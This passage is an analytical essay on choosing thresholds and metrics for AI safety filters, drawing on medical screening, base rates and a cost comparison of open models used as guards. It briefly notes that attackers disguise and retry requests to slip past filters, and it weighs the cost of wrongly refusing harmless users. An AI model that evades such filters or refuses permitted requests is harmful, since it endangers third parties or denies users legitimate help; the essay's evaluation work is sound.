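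Hand worked out what kind of average this is. Suppose that the operator always picks the best threshold for the costs at hand. The area then corresponds to regret averaged over different values of c, and the weight on each value comes from the distribution of the classifier's own scores. For a calibrated classifier the recipe is to pick an item at random, use its score as c, calculate the regret at that c, and repeat:

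area = 1 − (average regret) / [2π(1 − π)]

The average mostly reflects performance at λ = 19 for a guard that scores most prompts near 0.05, but at λ = 1 for a guard whose scores cluster around 0.5. Comparing their areas is, in Hand's analogy, like measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres and concluding that the one with the larger number is taller.

Hand gives an artificial example of two classifiers that both have an area of 0.75. The area puts about 70% of its weight on equal costs for one classifier and none for the other. In a real example, two simple models predicted whether a bank's customers would turn out to be good or bad. The second had the larger area (0.591 against 0.567), but the first did better when Hand applied the same cost weights to both. The differences were small, and neither model was much better than chance.

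None of this matters when one classifier's curve lies above the other's everywhere, since that classifier is better at every cost ratio. But curves often cross, especially when the classifiers are close in quality. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that dominated all the others.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the inconsistency comes from assuming optimal thresholds. Many operators have never seen a ROC curve, and the best threshold on test data may not be the best in use. If every value of c is equally likely and the operator sets the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen item, the expected loss falls linearly as the area rises, with the same cost weights for every classifier. This makes the area consistent, but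 choosing thresholds this way is an odd description of how people run filters. On the paper's 0-to-1 scale, even a classifier that ranks every item perfectly has an expected loss of a quarter, because many of the random thresholds are bad. Flach and colleagues also note that Hand's criticism doesn't affect the area's meaning as a measure of ranking, which seems right. But neither account makes the area a measure of how well a filter will do for an operator who has to choose one threshold.

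Ranking is what counts when human reviewers can read only a fixed number of flagged conversations a day. If they read exactly 100, each additional harmful conversation among the 100 means one fewer false alarm and one fewer miss, so the filter that catches the most harmful conversations is best whatever the cost ratio. Flores and colleagues recommend the ROC area for cases where such a limit exists but isn't known in advance. This reasoning doesn't apply to a filter that blocks automatically, because it has no daily quota.

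### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a classifier's score and the true label, which is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, so lower is better. The guard in the earlier example gave 0.9 and 0.6 to two harmful requests, 0.7 to a film director's harmless question and 0.1 to a question about cake. Its Brier score is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.01)/4, or about 0.17.

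The Brier score is exactly twice the average regret over all values of c from 0 to 1, assuming that the operator always sets the threshold at c. For example, the director's harmless question, with a score of 0.7, is blocked at every threshold up to 0.7, and each time the false alarm costs c. Adding up those costs gives 0.7²/2, half the squared error. The same sum works for harmful items. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two in their main text but include it in their proof.) Because the operator takes the scores at face value, the Brier score penalises bad calibration as well as bad ranking.

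Unlike the ROC area, the Brier score has the same cost weights for every classifier. Whether they are sensible weights is another matter. Hand thought that an even spread over c gives too much weight to extreme costs, and proposed the H measure, which by default gives most weight to equal costs and tapers off towards both ends. Hand admits that the exact shape is arbitrary and advises researchers who know something about the costs to use their own weights as well. According to Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), the measure has become widely adopted. Translated into cost ratios, the two sets of weights are:

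| How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm | Share of weight in the Brier score | Share of weight in the default H measure |
|---|---|---|
| Less bad | 50% | 50% |
| 1 to 9 times as bad | 40% | 47% |
| 9 to 99 times as bad | 9% | 2.8% |
| More than 99 times as bad | 1% | 0.03% |

Hand's objection seems to lead to the wrong weighting for a filter meant to stop help with weapons. The Brier score gives half its weight to cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only a hundredth to cases where a miss is at least a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. The H measure gives those cases even less. Log loss, which developers commonly use in training, gives more weight to the extremes. It weights the range where a miss is 1 to 10 times as bad the same as the range where it is 10 to 100 times as bad.

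### Averaging over plausible costs only

Medical statisticians had made a similar complaint about the Brier score in 2017, arguing that it averages over costs that no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues reran the statisticians' simulation, in which 20% of patients have a disease. A test that declares everyone healthy scored 0.20, much better than the 0.41 of a highly sensitive test. A filter that blocks nothing could score well in the same way.

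They fix this by averaging only over a plausible range of costs. In the simulation they used values of c from 5% to 20%, which means a miss is 4 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The sensitive test then had the best score of the eight tests compared, at 0.12, and declaring everyone healthy had the worst, at 0.35.

Any score outside the range moves to the nearest end, as do the labels 0 and 1. The bounded score is the Brier score of the adjusted predictions minus that of the adjusted labels, divided by the width of the range. Someone who thinks that a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm would use a range of about 0.01 to 0.09. Differences between scores above 0.09 then don't matter, because the operator would block all of those items, including the question about cake, which scored 0.1. When misses are this much worse than false alarms, a guard is only useful if it gives harmless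 items very low scores, which a test centred on 0.5 barely measures.

Restricting the range of thresholds can change which model performs best. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer, for use in decisions about preventive treatment. Guidelines put the threshold for treatment between 1.66% and 3% risk. One model, which they had tuned for a threshold of 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others), but it had the lowest regret within the range doctors use.

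Averaging over a range of cost ratios, even a narrow one, also assumes that the costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to the same total in every situation, so that one must fall as the other rises. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows this and finds that the assumption often fails in medicine. It probably fails for chatbots too. Suppose an operator expects to use a filter half the time in a setting where a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and half the time in one where a miss is 99 times as bad. If a wrong refusal is equally annoying in both settings, a miss is on average 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If the total cost is fixed, as in the Brier score, a miss counts as only 2.9 times as bad on average. This problem doesn't arise at a single cost ratio, where choosing by regret gives the same system as choosing by net benefit,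 the measure used in medical screening.

### Which scores researchers use

Flores and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, to identify which metrics were reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with binary classifiers, accuracy was reported by 55.8% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported the ROC area and 33.6% reported accuracy. Few papers at any of the conferences reported the Brier score or log loss. People checked only a handful of the model's results, so the percentages are approximate, but the preference for accuracy and ROC area is too strong to be explained by misreadings.

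Few of these papers are about safety filters, but the studies of guard models described earlier similarly report accuracy, F1 or an area under a curve as their main results.

### How often a score picks the wrong system

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, argue from decision theory that a valid score must be a weighted sum of the four outcomes, with weights that reflect what each outcome is worth and don't depend on the classifier. Accuracy and recall meet this condition, and recall is the right score for someone who cares only about misses. F1, precision and the ROC area don't meet it, so whatever the outcomes are worth, these scores will rank some pairs of classifiers in the wrong order.

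They illustrate the danger with an invented factory that sorts components into two types. One classifier is right 75% of the time and has a much higher F1 score than the other, which is right 62% of the time. But mistaking one type for the other costs $335, while the opposite mistake costs $35. The more accurate classifier makes slightly more of the expensive mistakes and loses $3.50 per component, while the less accurate one earns $3.50 per component.

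To estimate how often this happens, Dyrland and colleagues ran a simulation. They drew a random table of true values for the four outcomes, scaled from 0 to 1, and then two random classifiers, each of which got between half and all of each class right. They checked whether each score ranked the two correctly, and repeated this a million times. Accuracy ranked 8.7% of pairs wrongly, the lowest rate of any standard score they tried. When they instead ranked the classifiers using the true table with random errors added to its values, with a standard deviation of 0.1, only 4% of pairs were wrong. The tables with errors did better than the standard scores until the standard deviation reached between 0.15 and 0.25, by which point the tables contained little information about the true costs.

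So a rough guess at the costs is better than a standard score, at least under these assumptions. Dyrland and colleagues call their answer cursory, since no one has surveyed the costs in real classification problems. Their random tables were spread evenly on both sides of equal costs, which favours accuracy. Few of the tables had one error a hundred times as bad as the other. If misses are that much worse, accuracy would probably do worse than 8.7%. The inaccurate tables might also do worse, because an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn a ratio of 10 into a ratio of 100.

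The same work contains the best defence of accuracy. When someone is unsure of the costs, decision theory recommends averaging over the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who knows nothing about the costs has as much reason to think misses are worse as to think false alarms are, so the two costs average out as equal and accuracy is the natural score. But few people who run a safety filter know that little. Someone who is sure only that a miss is worse than a false alarm, not by how much, can already choose B over A.

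## How does medical screening weigh a missed case against a false alarm?

Doctors weigh the same two errors whenever they act on an imperfect test. A missed cancer may become incurable, and a false alarm can put a healthy person through a painful biopsy. Since the 1970s, medical researchers have developed methods to turn a judgment about these harms into a threshold for acting, and to check whether a test is worth using at that threshold.

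### The threshold rule

In 1975, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list the assumptions behind this question in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*. There is one possible illness, which has an effective treatment, and the doctor has to decide whether to treat without being sure of the diagnosis. Treatment leaves a sick patient better off and a healthy one worse off.

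Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let B be how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and H how much worse off a healthy patient is. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)H. The doctor should treat when the gain is larger, which means when:

p > H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

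A missed case loses the benefit B, and a false alarm causes the harm H. The ratio λ is therefore B/H, and the threshold is 1/(1 + λ), the same as for a calibrated filter.

Rothblum and Yona (2022) repeat a numerical example for colorectal cancer in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*. An undetected cancer has a value of −100 and a detected one −11, because early detection lowers the chance of death but the procedure has risks. A needless procedure has a value of −1, for the risk of bleeding or a perforated colon, and leaving a healthy person alone has a value of 0. The benefit of detecting a cancer (B) is then 89 and the harm of a needless procedure (H) is 1, so the doctor should perform the procedure whenever the risk of cancer is above 1/90, or about 1.1%.

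Few doctors could give such values with confidence, but many can say how many procedures they would do to find one case. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of a urologist who would biopsy up to ten men to find one high-grade prostate cancer. This urologist accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, which implies a risk threshold of 10% and treats a delayed diagnosis as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. Men whose risk is above 10% need fewer biopsies per cancer found, so a clinic that biopsies every man at or above the threshold will do fewer than nine needless biopsies per cancer overall.

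The rule also assumes that the predicted probabilities are accurate. Suppose the threshold is 5%, which implies that treating a healthy patient is a nineteenth as bad as failing to treat a sick one. A model estimates a patient's risk at 4%, but the true risk could be higher or lower. Rothblum and Yona show that someone who wants to limit the worst possible loss should then use a threshold below 5%. A guard model's scores can also be badly calibrated, so an operator who considers misses much worse than false alarms has a similar reason to set the threshold lower than the formula gives.

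### The best point on an ROC curve

Many tests give a value on a scale instead of a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) described how to do this with decision theory. Lowering the cut-off slightly moves the test up its ROC curve. The share of cases caught rises by a small amount ΔT, and the false-alarm rate rises by ΔF. Per person tested, that is πΔT more cases caught, each worth λ false alarms, and (1 − π)ΔF more false alarms. Lowering the cut-off is worthwhile as long as λπΔT is greater than (1 − π)ΔF, or:

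ΔT / ΔF > (1 − π) / (πλ)

The left-hand side is the slope of the curve. A typical curve is steep at the bottom left and flattens towards the top right, so the best point is where the slope has fallen to (1 − π)/(πλ). With a prevalence of 10%, that slope is 9 if the two errors are equally bad, 1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.1 if it is 90 times as bad. The best point therefore moves further up the curve as a miss becomes worse relative to a false alarm.

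The line between Systems A and B, the two hypothetical filters, has a slope of exactly 9, so they tie when the two errors are equally bad.

Prevalence appears in the slope but not in the threshold rule because a calibrated probability, unlike a raw test value, already accounts for it.

### Net benefit

Knowing the right threshold doesn't tell a doctor whether a particular test is worth using. Net benefit does this by putting both errors on one scale. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had the core idea in 1884: multiply the correct alarms by the profit from each, subtract the false alarms multiplied by the loss from each, and divide by the number of cases. Dividing Peirce's formula by the profit gives the modern version, as *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* shows:

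net benefit = TP/N − (1/λ) × FP/N

N is the number of people tested. At a threshold of t, 1/λ is t/(1 − t).

Vickers and colleagues work through a hypothetical study of 100 men with raised levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. The usual practice is to biopsy them all, which would find 25 high-grade cancers at the price of 75 needless biopsies. A new blood marker is high in 72 of the men, 22 of whom have a high-grade cancer. Relying on the marker would avoid 25 needless biopsies but miss three cancers. The net benefit per 100 men depends on the threshold:

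| Threshold | λ | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy if marker is high | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 21.1 | 19.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.5 | −25.0 | −11.3 | 0 |

The unit is cancers found, so at a threshold of 10%, using the marker is as good as finding 16.4 cancers with no needless biopsies. Biopsying everyone is slightly better at that threshold. Compared with biopsying everyone, the marker misses three cancers and avoids 25 needless biopsies, so it is the better choice only when missing the three cancers is less bad than doing the 25 biopsies. That means a λ below 8.3, or a threshold above about 11%. At 40% the marker still beats biopsying everyone, but biopsying no one is better than either. A test is therefore worth using only at thresholds where it beats both treating everyone and treating no one. A doctor couldn't tell which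 thresholds those are from the marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% alone.

Similarly, a filter should do better than both blocking everything and blocking nothing. On the 1,000 prompts in the worked example, blocking everything would catch the 40 harmful prompts that A misses but also block 890 harmless ones that A allows. Blocking everything is therefore better than using A if a miss is more than about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. For B, the threshold is 171 times. An operator who considers misses worse than that would do better, on those prompts, to switch the chatbot off than to rely on B.

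### Reading a decision curve

In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin proposed plotting net benefit against the threshold, with one line each for using the test, treating everyone, and treating no one. The line for treating no one is flat at zero. The line for treating everyone starts at the prevalence on the left, where false alarms carry almost no weight, and falls as the threshold rises, crossing zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. A doctor finds the threshold that matches the patient's preferences and picks the option with the highest line there. If one option is highest across the whole range of plausible thresholds, nobody has to agree on an exact one.

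In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) use data from 740 men who had a biopsy because of high PSA, 192 of whom had cancer. A statistical model did better than biopsying everyone at thresholds above about 10%, and better than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%. The model was therefore the best of the three options across the 10% to 40% range where the researchers thought most men's thresholds would lie. They reasoned that someone who required a 50% risk before having a biopsy would be treating a needless biopsy as just as bad as a missed cancer. They also warn that a decision curve drawn from the same data used to build a model can make a useless model look valuable.

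Decision curves can also reveal when a model ranks patients well but gives them the wrong probabilities. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten. The area under the ROC curve would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and skip the biopsy. In a British comparison of two models for heart disease, the Framingham model had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used threshold, while a model built on British patients had a higher net benefit.

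When the test itself is a burden, researchers also subtract that burden from the net benefit. If doctors would do at most 30 MRI scans to find one high-grade cancer, even if the scans were always accurate, researchers subtract 1/30 at every threshold. A similar deduction would be appropriate for a filter that slowed every answer.

The method is popular but not always well understood. Vickers and colleagues have been to meetings where speakers showed a decision curve and then admitted to not understanding it.

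### Cost curves

Computer scientists use a similar graph, the cost curve. Its vertical axis is the average loss, so lower is better. Its horizontal axis is the false alarm's share of the combined cost of the two errors, which is c from the previous section. Each threshold on an ROC curve becomes a straight line on this graph. The lower edge of these lines shows the smallest loss the classifier could achieve if the operator always chose the best threshold for the costs.

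Millard and colleagues found that a decision curve corresponds closely to one kind of cost curve, the Brier curve, in which the operator treats the scores as calibrated probabilities and sets the threshold at c. At any single threshold, the same model does better on both graphs, but gaps at different thresholds aren't comparable, so averaging either curve has the same problem as averaging regret over a range of costs. The gap between the Brier curve and the lower edge shows the loss from poor calibration, which the developer could reduce by rescaling the scores without building a new model. An ordinary decision curve doesn't show this loss separately, so Millard and colleagues suggest adding a line for the best net benefit that recalibration could achieve.

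### Where the weights come from

This arithmetic doesn't supply λ. Vickers and colleagues think a rough range is enough, and their 2016 paper shows how a urologist might justify one for high-grade prostate cancer. The urologist's own threshold is about 10%, but some colleagues would biopsy at 6% or 7%. The urologist thinks nobody should biopsy below 5%. An average 70-year-old has roughly that risk, so a lower threshold would mean biopsying almost every 70-year-old, which doctors don't do. The infection rate after a biopsy is also around 4%. Few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were above 20%, so the range is 5% to 20%, which puts λ between 4 and 19. This approach bases the weights on cases that doctors already agree about, so it can only be as good as existing practice.

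A panel can also weigh the harms directly. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, asked postgraduate students with healthcare experience, most of them doctors, to list the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act. Each student then divided 100 points among the harms. The share given to acting wrongly is the threshold. Two groups considered when to switch HIV patients to second-line drugs without a reliable test. One group set the threshold at 24%, and the other at 46%, then 42% when it repeated the exercise. The first group thought a miss was about three times as bad as a false alarm, while the second thought it was only slightly worse.

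The thresholds also depended on the method of asking. For drug-resistant tuberculosis, the points gave thresholds of 50% to 61%, but students' choices for individual patients described on paper implied a threshold of 36%. These were small groups in a classroom exercise, but the results suggest that even well-informed people can't supply a precise λ.

People who undergo screening may view false alarms very differently from doctors. For *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (2000), Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues posted a questionnaire to 800 randomly selected American women in 1997 and analysed the answers of 479 who had never had breast cancer. They asked how many false positives the women would accept for each life that mammography saved. About 63% would accept 500 or more, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. The researchers estimated the real number at between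 30 and 200 per life saved.

The women don't seem to have given these answers because they didn't know what a false alarm is like. Among the 76 who had been through one, including a biopsy, 71% would accept at least 500 false alarms and 39% at least 10,000. Overestimating the benefit of mammography doesn't explain the answers either. The most common guess was that it halves the risk of dying from breast cancer, when the best estimate at the time was a reduction of about a third, and that error is far too small to account for an answer of 10,000. But 62% of the women didn't want to consider false alarms at all when deciding about screening, so some who gave the largest numbers may have been refusing to make the trade. The respondents were also wealthier and better educated than average, and almost all of them were white.

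The answers count false alarms per life saved, whereas λ counts them per cancer found. If one detected cancer in ten led to a saved life, 500 false alarms per life would mean 50 per cancer. A later European survey of 1,018 women came closer to measuring λ. According to a *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, over 60% would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, which is about seven false alarms per cancer. This is compatible with the American survey, since women who accept seven might also accept many more.

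### The harm of false alarms and overdiagnosis

Women may be willing to accept false alarms and still suffer from them. In Europe, about 20% of women screened every two years from age 50 to 69 have at least one false positive, and 3% have a needless biopsy, according to *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*. Six months after a false positive, only 64% of the women had been told that they were free of cancer. (A positive mammogram normally leads to more tests, not straight to treatment, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds a second threshold for that situation.)

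In *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990) interviewed 126 women 18 months after a false positive. They found that 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women whose result had been negative. Seven called the false positive the worst thing that had ever happened to them, yet 98% said they would go for screening again. Other studies disagree about how long the distress lasts. European studies found effects after three years, while an American study found that anxiety had faded within a year.

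People's intentions to return for screening may not reliably predict whether they do. *The WISDOM Study* reports that a single false positive can reduce attendance at later screenings by 37%. If so, some false alarms lead to missed cancers later, and λ can't be set as if the two errors were entirely separate.

Screening can also lead to overdiagnosis, which *The Challenges of Screening Mammography in Racial/Ethnic Minority Populations* defines as finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. The test is correct, so the case counts as a true positive, but treating it can only do harm. Researchers can avoid crediting a test for such cases by defining the target more narrowly, which is why the prostate examples from 2016 and 2019 count only high-grade cancers.

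Few of the women in the American survey knew about overdiagnosis. Only 7% agreed that some breast cancers grow too slowly ever to affect a woman's health. After reading a short explanation of one type that may never become invasive, 60% wanted to consider it when deciding about screening, while 38% wanted to consider false positives. A survey of acceptable false alarms can therefore leave out a harm that people would care about more if they knew about it. Informing people isn't easy. In an Italian trial, *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice*, 38% of women who used the decision aid knew about overdiagnosis, compared with 25% of those who got a standard brochure.

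Because most people who attend screening are healthy, health authorities ask for more than a good test. In a 1968 report for the World Health Organization, Wilson and Jungner set out ten criteria that are still the usual starting point. The disease should be an important problem, with a well-understood course and an early stage that doctors can recognise. Doctors should have an accepted treatment, the facilities to provide it and an agreed policy on whom to treat. Only two criteria are about the test itself, which should be suitable and acceptable to the public. The cost should be reasonable relative to other medical spending, and screening should be a continuing process, not a single campaign.

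### Where the analogy with content safety fails

The arithmetic of thresholds and net benefit also applies to a filter, and so does the problem of overdiagnosis. Someone who asks a chatbot for a bomb recipe out of idle curiosity has made a harmful request by most definitions. Refusing it counts as a catch, even though the refusal may have prevented nothing. The calculation has to account for how rarely such requests lead to an attack, but only once. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a similar mistake in medicine, where the chance of a second blood clot can be counted both as the probability of disease and as part of the benefit of treatment. If a guard's score estimates the chance that a request will lead to real damage, then λ should reflect how bad that damage would be, with no further discount for requests that lead to none.

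Adaptation is a more serious difficulty. A person who wants help with a weapon can disguise the request and try again after each refusal, whereas a tumour doesn't change its appearance when a hospital changes its cut-off. If a filter missed 5% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the miss rate for a single prompt is still a poor guide to a persistent attacker's chance of success.

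Millard et al. and Flores et al. both assume that the share of positive cases is the same in testing and in use. But misusers can respond to the filter, changing both this share and the scores that harmful requests receive. An ROC curve measured on last year's jailbreaks may therefore show a trade-off that is no longer available. PolyGuard-8B did well on ordinary prompts but very badly on encoded ones, which shows how far performance can fall. The threshold rule would still hold if the probabilities were accurate, but they go out of date as attackers learn. Adaptation can also help the operator, because a strict filter may deter some misusers, but a fixed set of prompts can't measure that either.

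The other major difference is who bears the errors. A woman who accepts 500 false alarms per life saved knows that she may get one of the false alarms and that she may be the one whose life is saved. She can also decline screening if she disagrees with her doctor about the trade-off. When a chatbot refuses a student's chemistry question, the student usually gets nothing in return, while the victims of a missed harm may be strangers who have never used the chatbot. Users might reasonably prefer a low λ and potential victims a high one, so asking only one group would give a biased answer. Requests about self-harm are an exception, because the same person may suffer from either error.

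Infectious disease is a closer parallel to AI refusals than cancer is. Isolating someone who isn't infected harms that person, while failing to isolate someone who is infected mostly harms others. Jacobs and colleagues asked 15 students to make this choice for the early months of COVID-19, when there was no reliable test. The group chose to isolate people whose probability of infection was above 43%, which implies that a miss is only about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. One small class is weak evidence, and two weeks of isolation is a much greater burden than a refused question. But the result is a reason not to use the very large numbers from mammography surveys, where people were deciding what to put up with for their own protection.

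## How does the rarity of harmful requests change the choice?

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 blocked requests, or about 9%, are harmful. On a test set that is half harmful, 99% of the requests the same filter blocks would be harmful.

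| Share of requests that are harmful | Share of alarms that are correct | False alarms per harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 49% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 10.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 105 |

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds that an alarm is correct = π/(1 − π) × (share of harmful requests caught / false-alarm rate)

The second factor is 95 for this filter, too small to offset starting odds of 1 to 999. Catching every harmful request would raise the share of correct alarms only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

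Computer security had this problem long before chatbots. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that software that detects network intrusions needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful, because almost all network activity is innocent. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that people in the field still don't clearly know how low that rate has to be.

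A filter can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. This one raises 10.5 false alarms for each harmful request it catches, so it is better than no filter if a miss is more than 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would say that missing a request for help with a weapon is far worse than that.

A 1% false-alarm rate is realistic for a current system. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after responding. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, about 7% of those flags would be correct. Some filters raise far fewer false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a system that refuses only 0.05% of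 real traffic.

Small tests can't show whether a filter is that good. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall, which implies that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. Even if there were 1,000 prompts, only about 270 would have been harmless, and zero false alarms out of 270 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. When Anthropic ran the classifier on real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. The company still judged that it worked well, partly because a second tool, which reviewed flagged conversations in groups, identified these as harmless.

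### How common are harmful requests?

Published estimates range from one message in 10,000 to over a quarter of conversations, largely because they count different things.

*WildChat* (2024) is a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. The researchers ran two automatic detectors on the messages. Detoxify flagged 8.1% of user messages as toxic, and OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 6.05%. Only 3.7% were flagged by both, and 10.5% by at least one. "Toxic" also covers much more than dangerous requests. Of the user messages that Moderation flagged, 88.5% were sexual, which leaves about 0.7% of all user messages for every other category combined.

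Detectors also make false alarms, and these matter more when harm is rare. If 0.1% of messages were harmful, the filter in the first example would flag 1.1% of them, so anyone who took its flags as a measure of prevalence would overestimate it elevenfold. In principle, a researcher can correct for this:

π = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of harmful messages caught − false-alarm rate)

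But a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can distort the corrected estimate. If the researcher believed the false-alarm rate was 0.9% when it was 1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.2%, twice the true figure.

Who is in the sample also matters. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million conversations, comes from websites where people try out and compare models. According to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), these users put many of their adversarial and explicit prompts near the start, which is probably not how most people use a chatbot at work.

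At the high end, *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of emotional relationships between people and chatbots, found extremely harmful content in 26.8% of dialogues. That figure covers one particular kind of use, and it is a rate per dialogue, so it can't be compared directly with a rate per message. If 3% of messages were harmful and they occurred independently, 26% of ten-message dialogues would contain at least one. Harmful messages probably cluster in the same dialogues, which would lower that percentage.

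The lowest figures come from a company's own traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Most of these messages are probably from people in distress, not people asking for harmful help, so the figures don't estimate π for a misuse filter, but they do show how rare a serious category can be in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

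Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for requests about weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes many malicious operations, but it selects the most notable ones, which "aren't typical misuse", so we can't calculate a rate from them. An operator has to use private data to estimate π for the most dangerous requests. Figures of 1% or 5% are reasonable for a broad definition of harm but probably much too high for weapons.

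### Choosing a filter by cost

Hu compares models with a formula equivalent to regret, but with costs measured in false alarms:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

FA and Miss are the false-alarm and miss rates. Dividing by (1 − π) doesn't change which system is cheapest, and it leaves

FA + w × Miss, where w = λπ/(1 − π)

Prevalence and the cost ratio therefore affect the choice only through w. If a harm is ten times rarer but also ten times worse, w is almost the same.

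Hu concludes from this formula that OLMo-2-7B, which rarely raises false alarms but misses 54% of harmful items, is the preferred model when at most 5% of content is harmful. The comparison leaves out two options that every operator has, flagging nothing and flagging everything, which correspond to treating no one and treating everyone in medicine. The table below includes both, using the published rates for the six open general-purpose models and assuming 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

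| Option | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if λ = 10 | Total cost if λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 970 | 54 | 1,511 | 6,380 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,495 | 26 | 1,756 | 4,105 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,841 | 9 | 1,928 | 2,711 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2,693 | 8 | 2,768 | 3,443 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,990 | 10 | 4,092 | 5,010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8,395 | 8 | 8,472 | 9,165 |
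| Flag everything | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo has the lowest weighted error total of the six models, but the total with no filter is a third lower. OLMo prevents 46 misses, which are as bad as 460 false alarms, but it causes 970 false alarms. If a miss is 100 times as bad, a filter is clearly worthwhile, but then Qwen2.5-32B's total is less than half of OLMo's.

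Repeating this comparison at every value of w gives four ranges of w. Flagging nothing has a loss of w, and Qwen2.5-32B has a loss of 0.186 + 0.087w. Setting these equal gives the boundary between their ranges, where w is 0.186/0.913, or about 0.204. The other boundaries come from the same kind of equation.

| Cheapest option | w | λ at 5% prevalence | λ at 1% prevalence | λ at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
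| Flag nothing | Below 0.20 | Below 3.9 | Below 20 | Below about 200 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.20 to 7.2 | 3.9 to 136 | 20 to 710 | About 200 to 7,200 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 to 9.7 | 136 to 184 | 710 to 961 | About 7,200 to 9,700 |
| Flag everything | Above 9.7 | Above 184 | Above 961 | Above about 9,700 |

OLMo is never the best option. It has the lowest loss of the six models when w is below about 0.19, but flagging nothing has a lower loss throughout that range. OLMo only starts to beat flagging nothing at a w of 0.214, and by then Qwen2.5-32B has a lower loss than OLMo. Leaving out Qwen2.5-32B, which Hu excludes from the main ranking because it ran under slightly different conditions, doesn't change this, because Qwen2.5-7B overtakes OLMo before OLMo beats flagging nothing.

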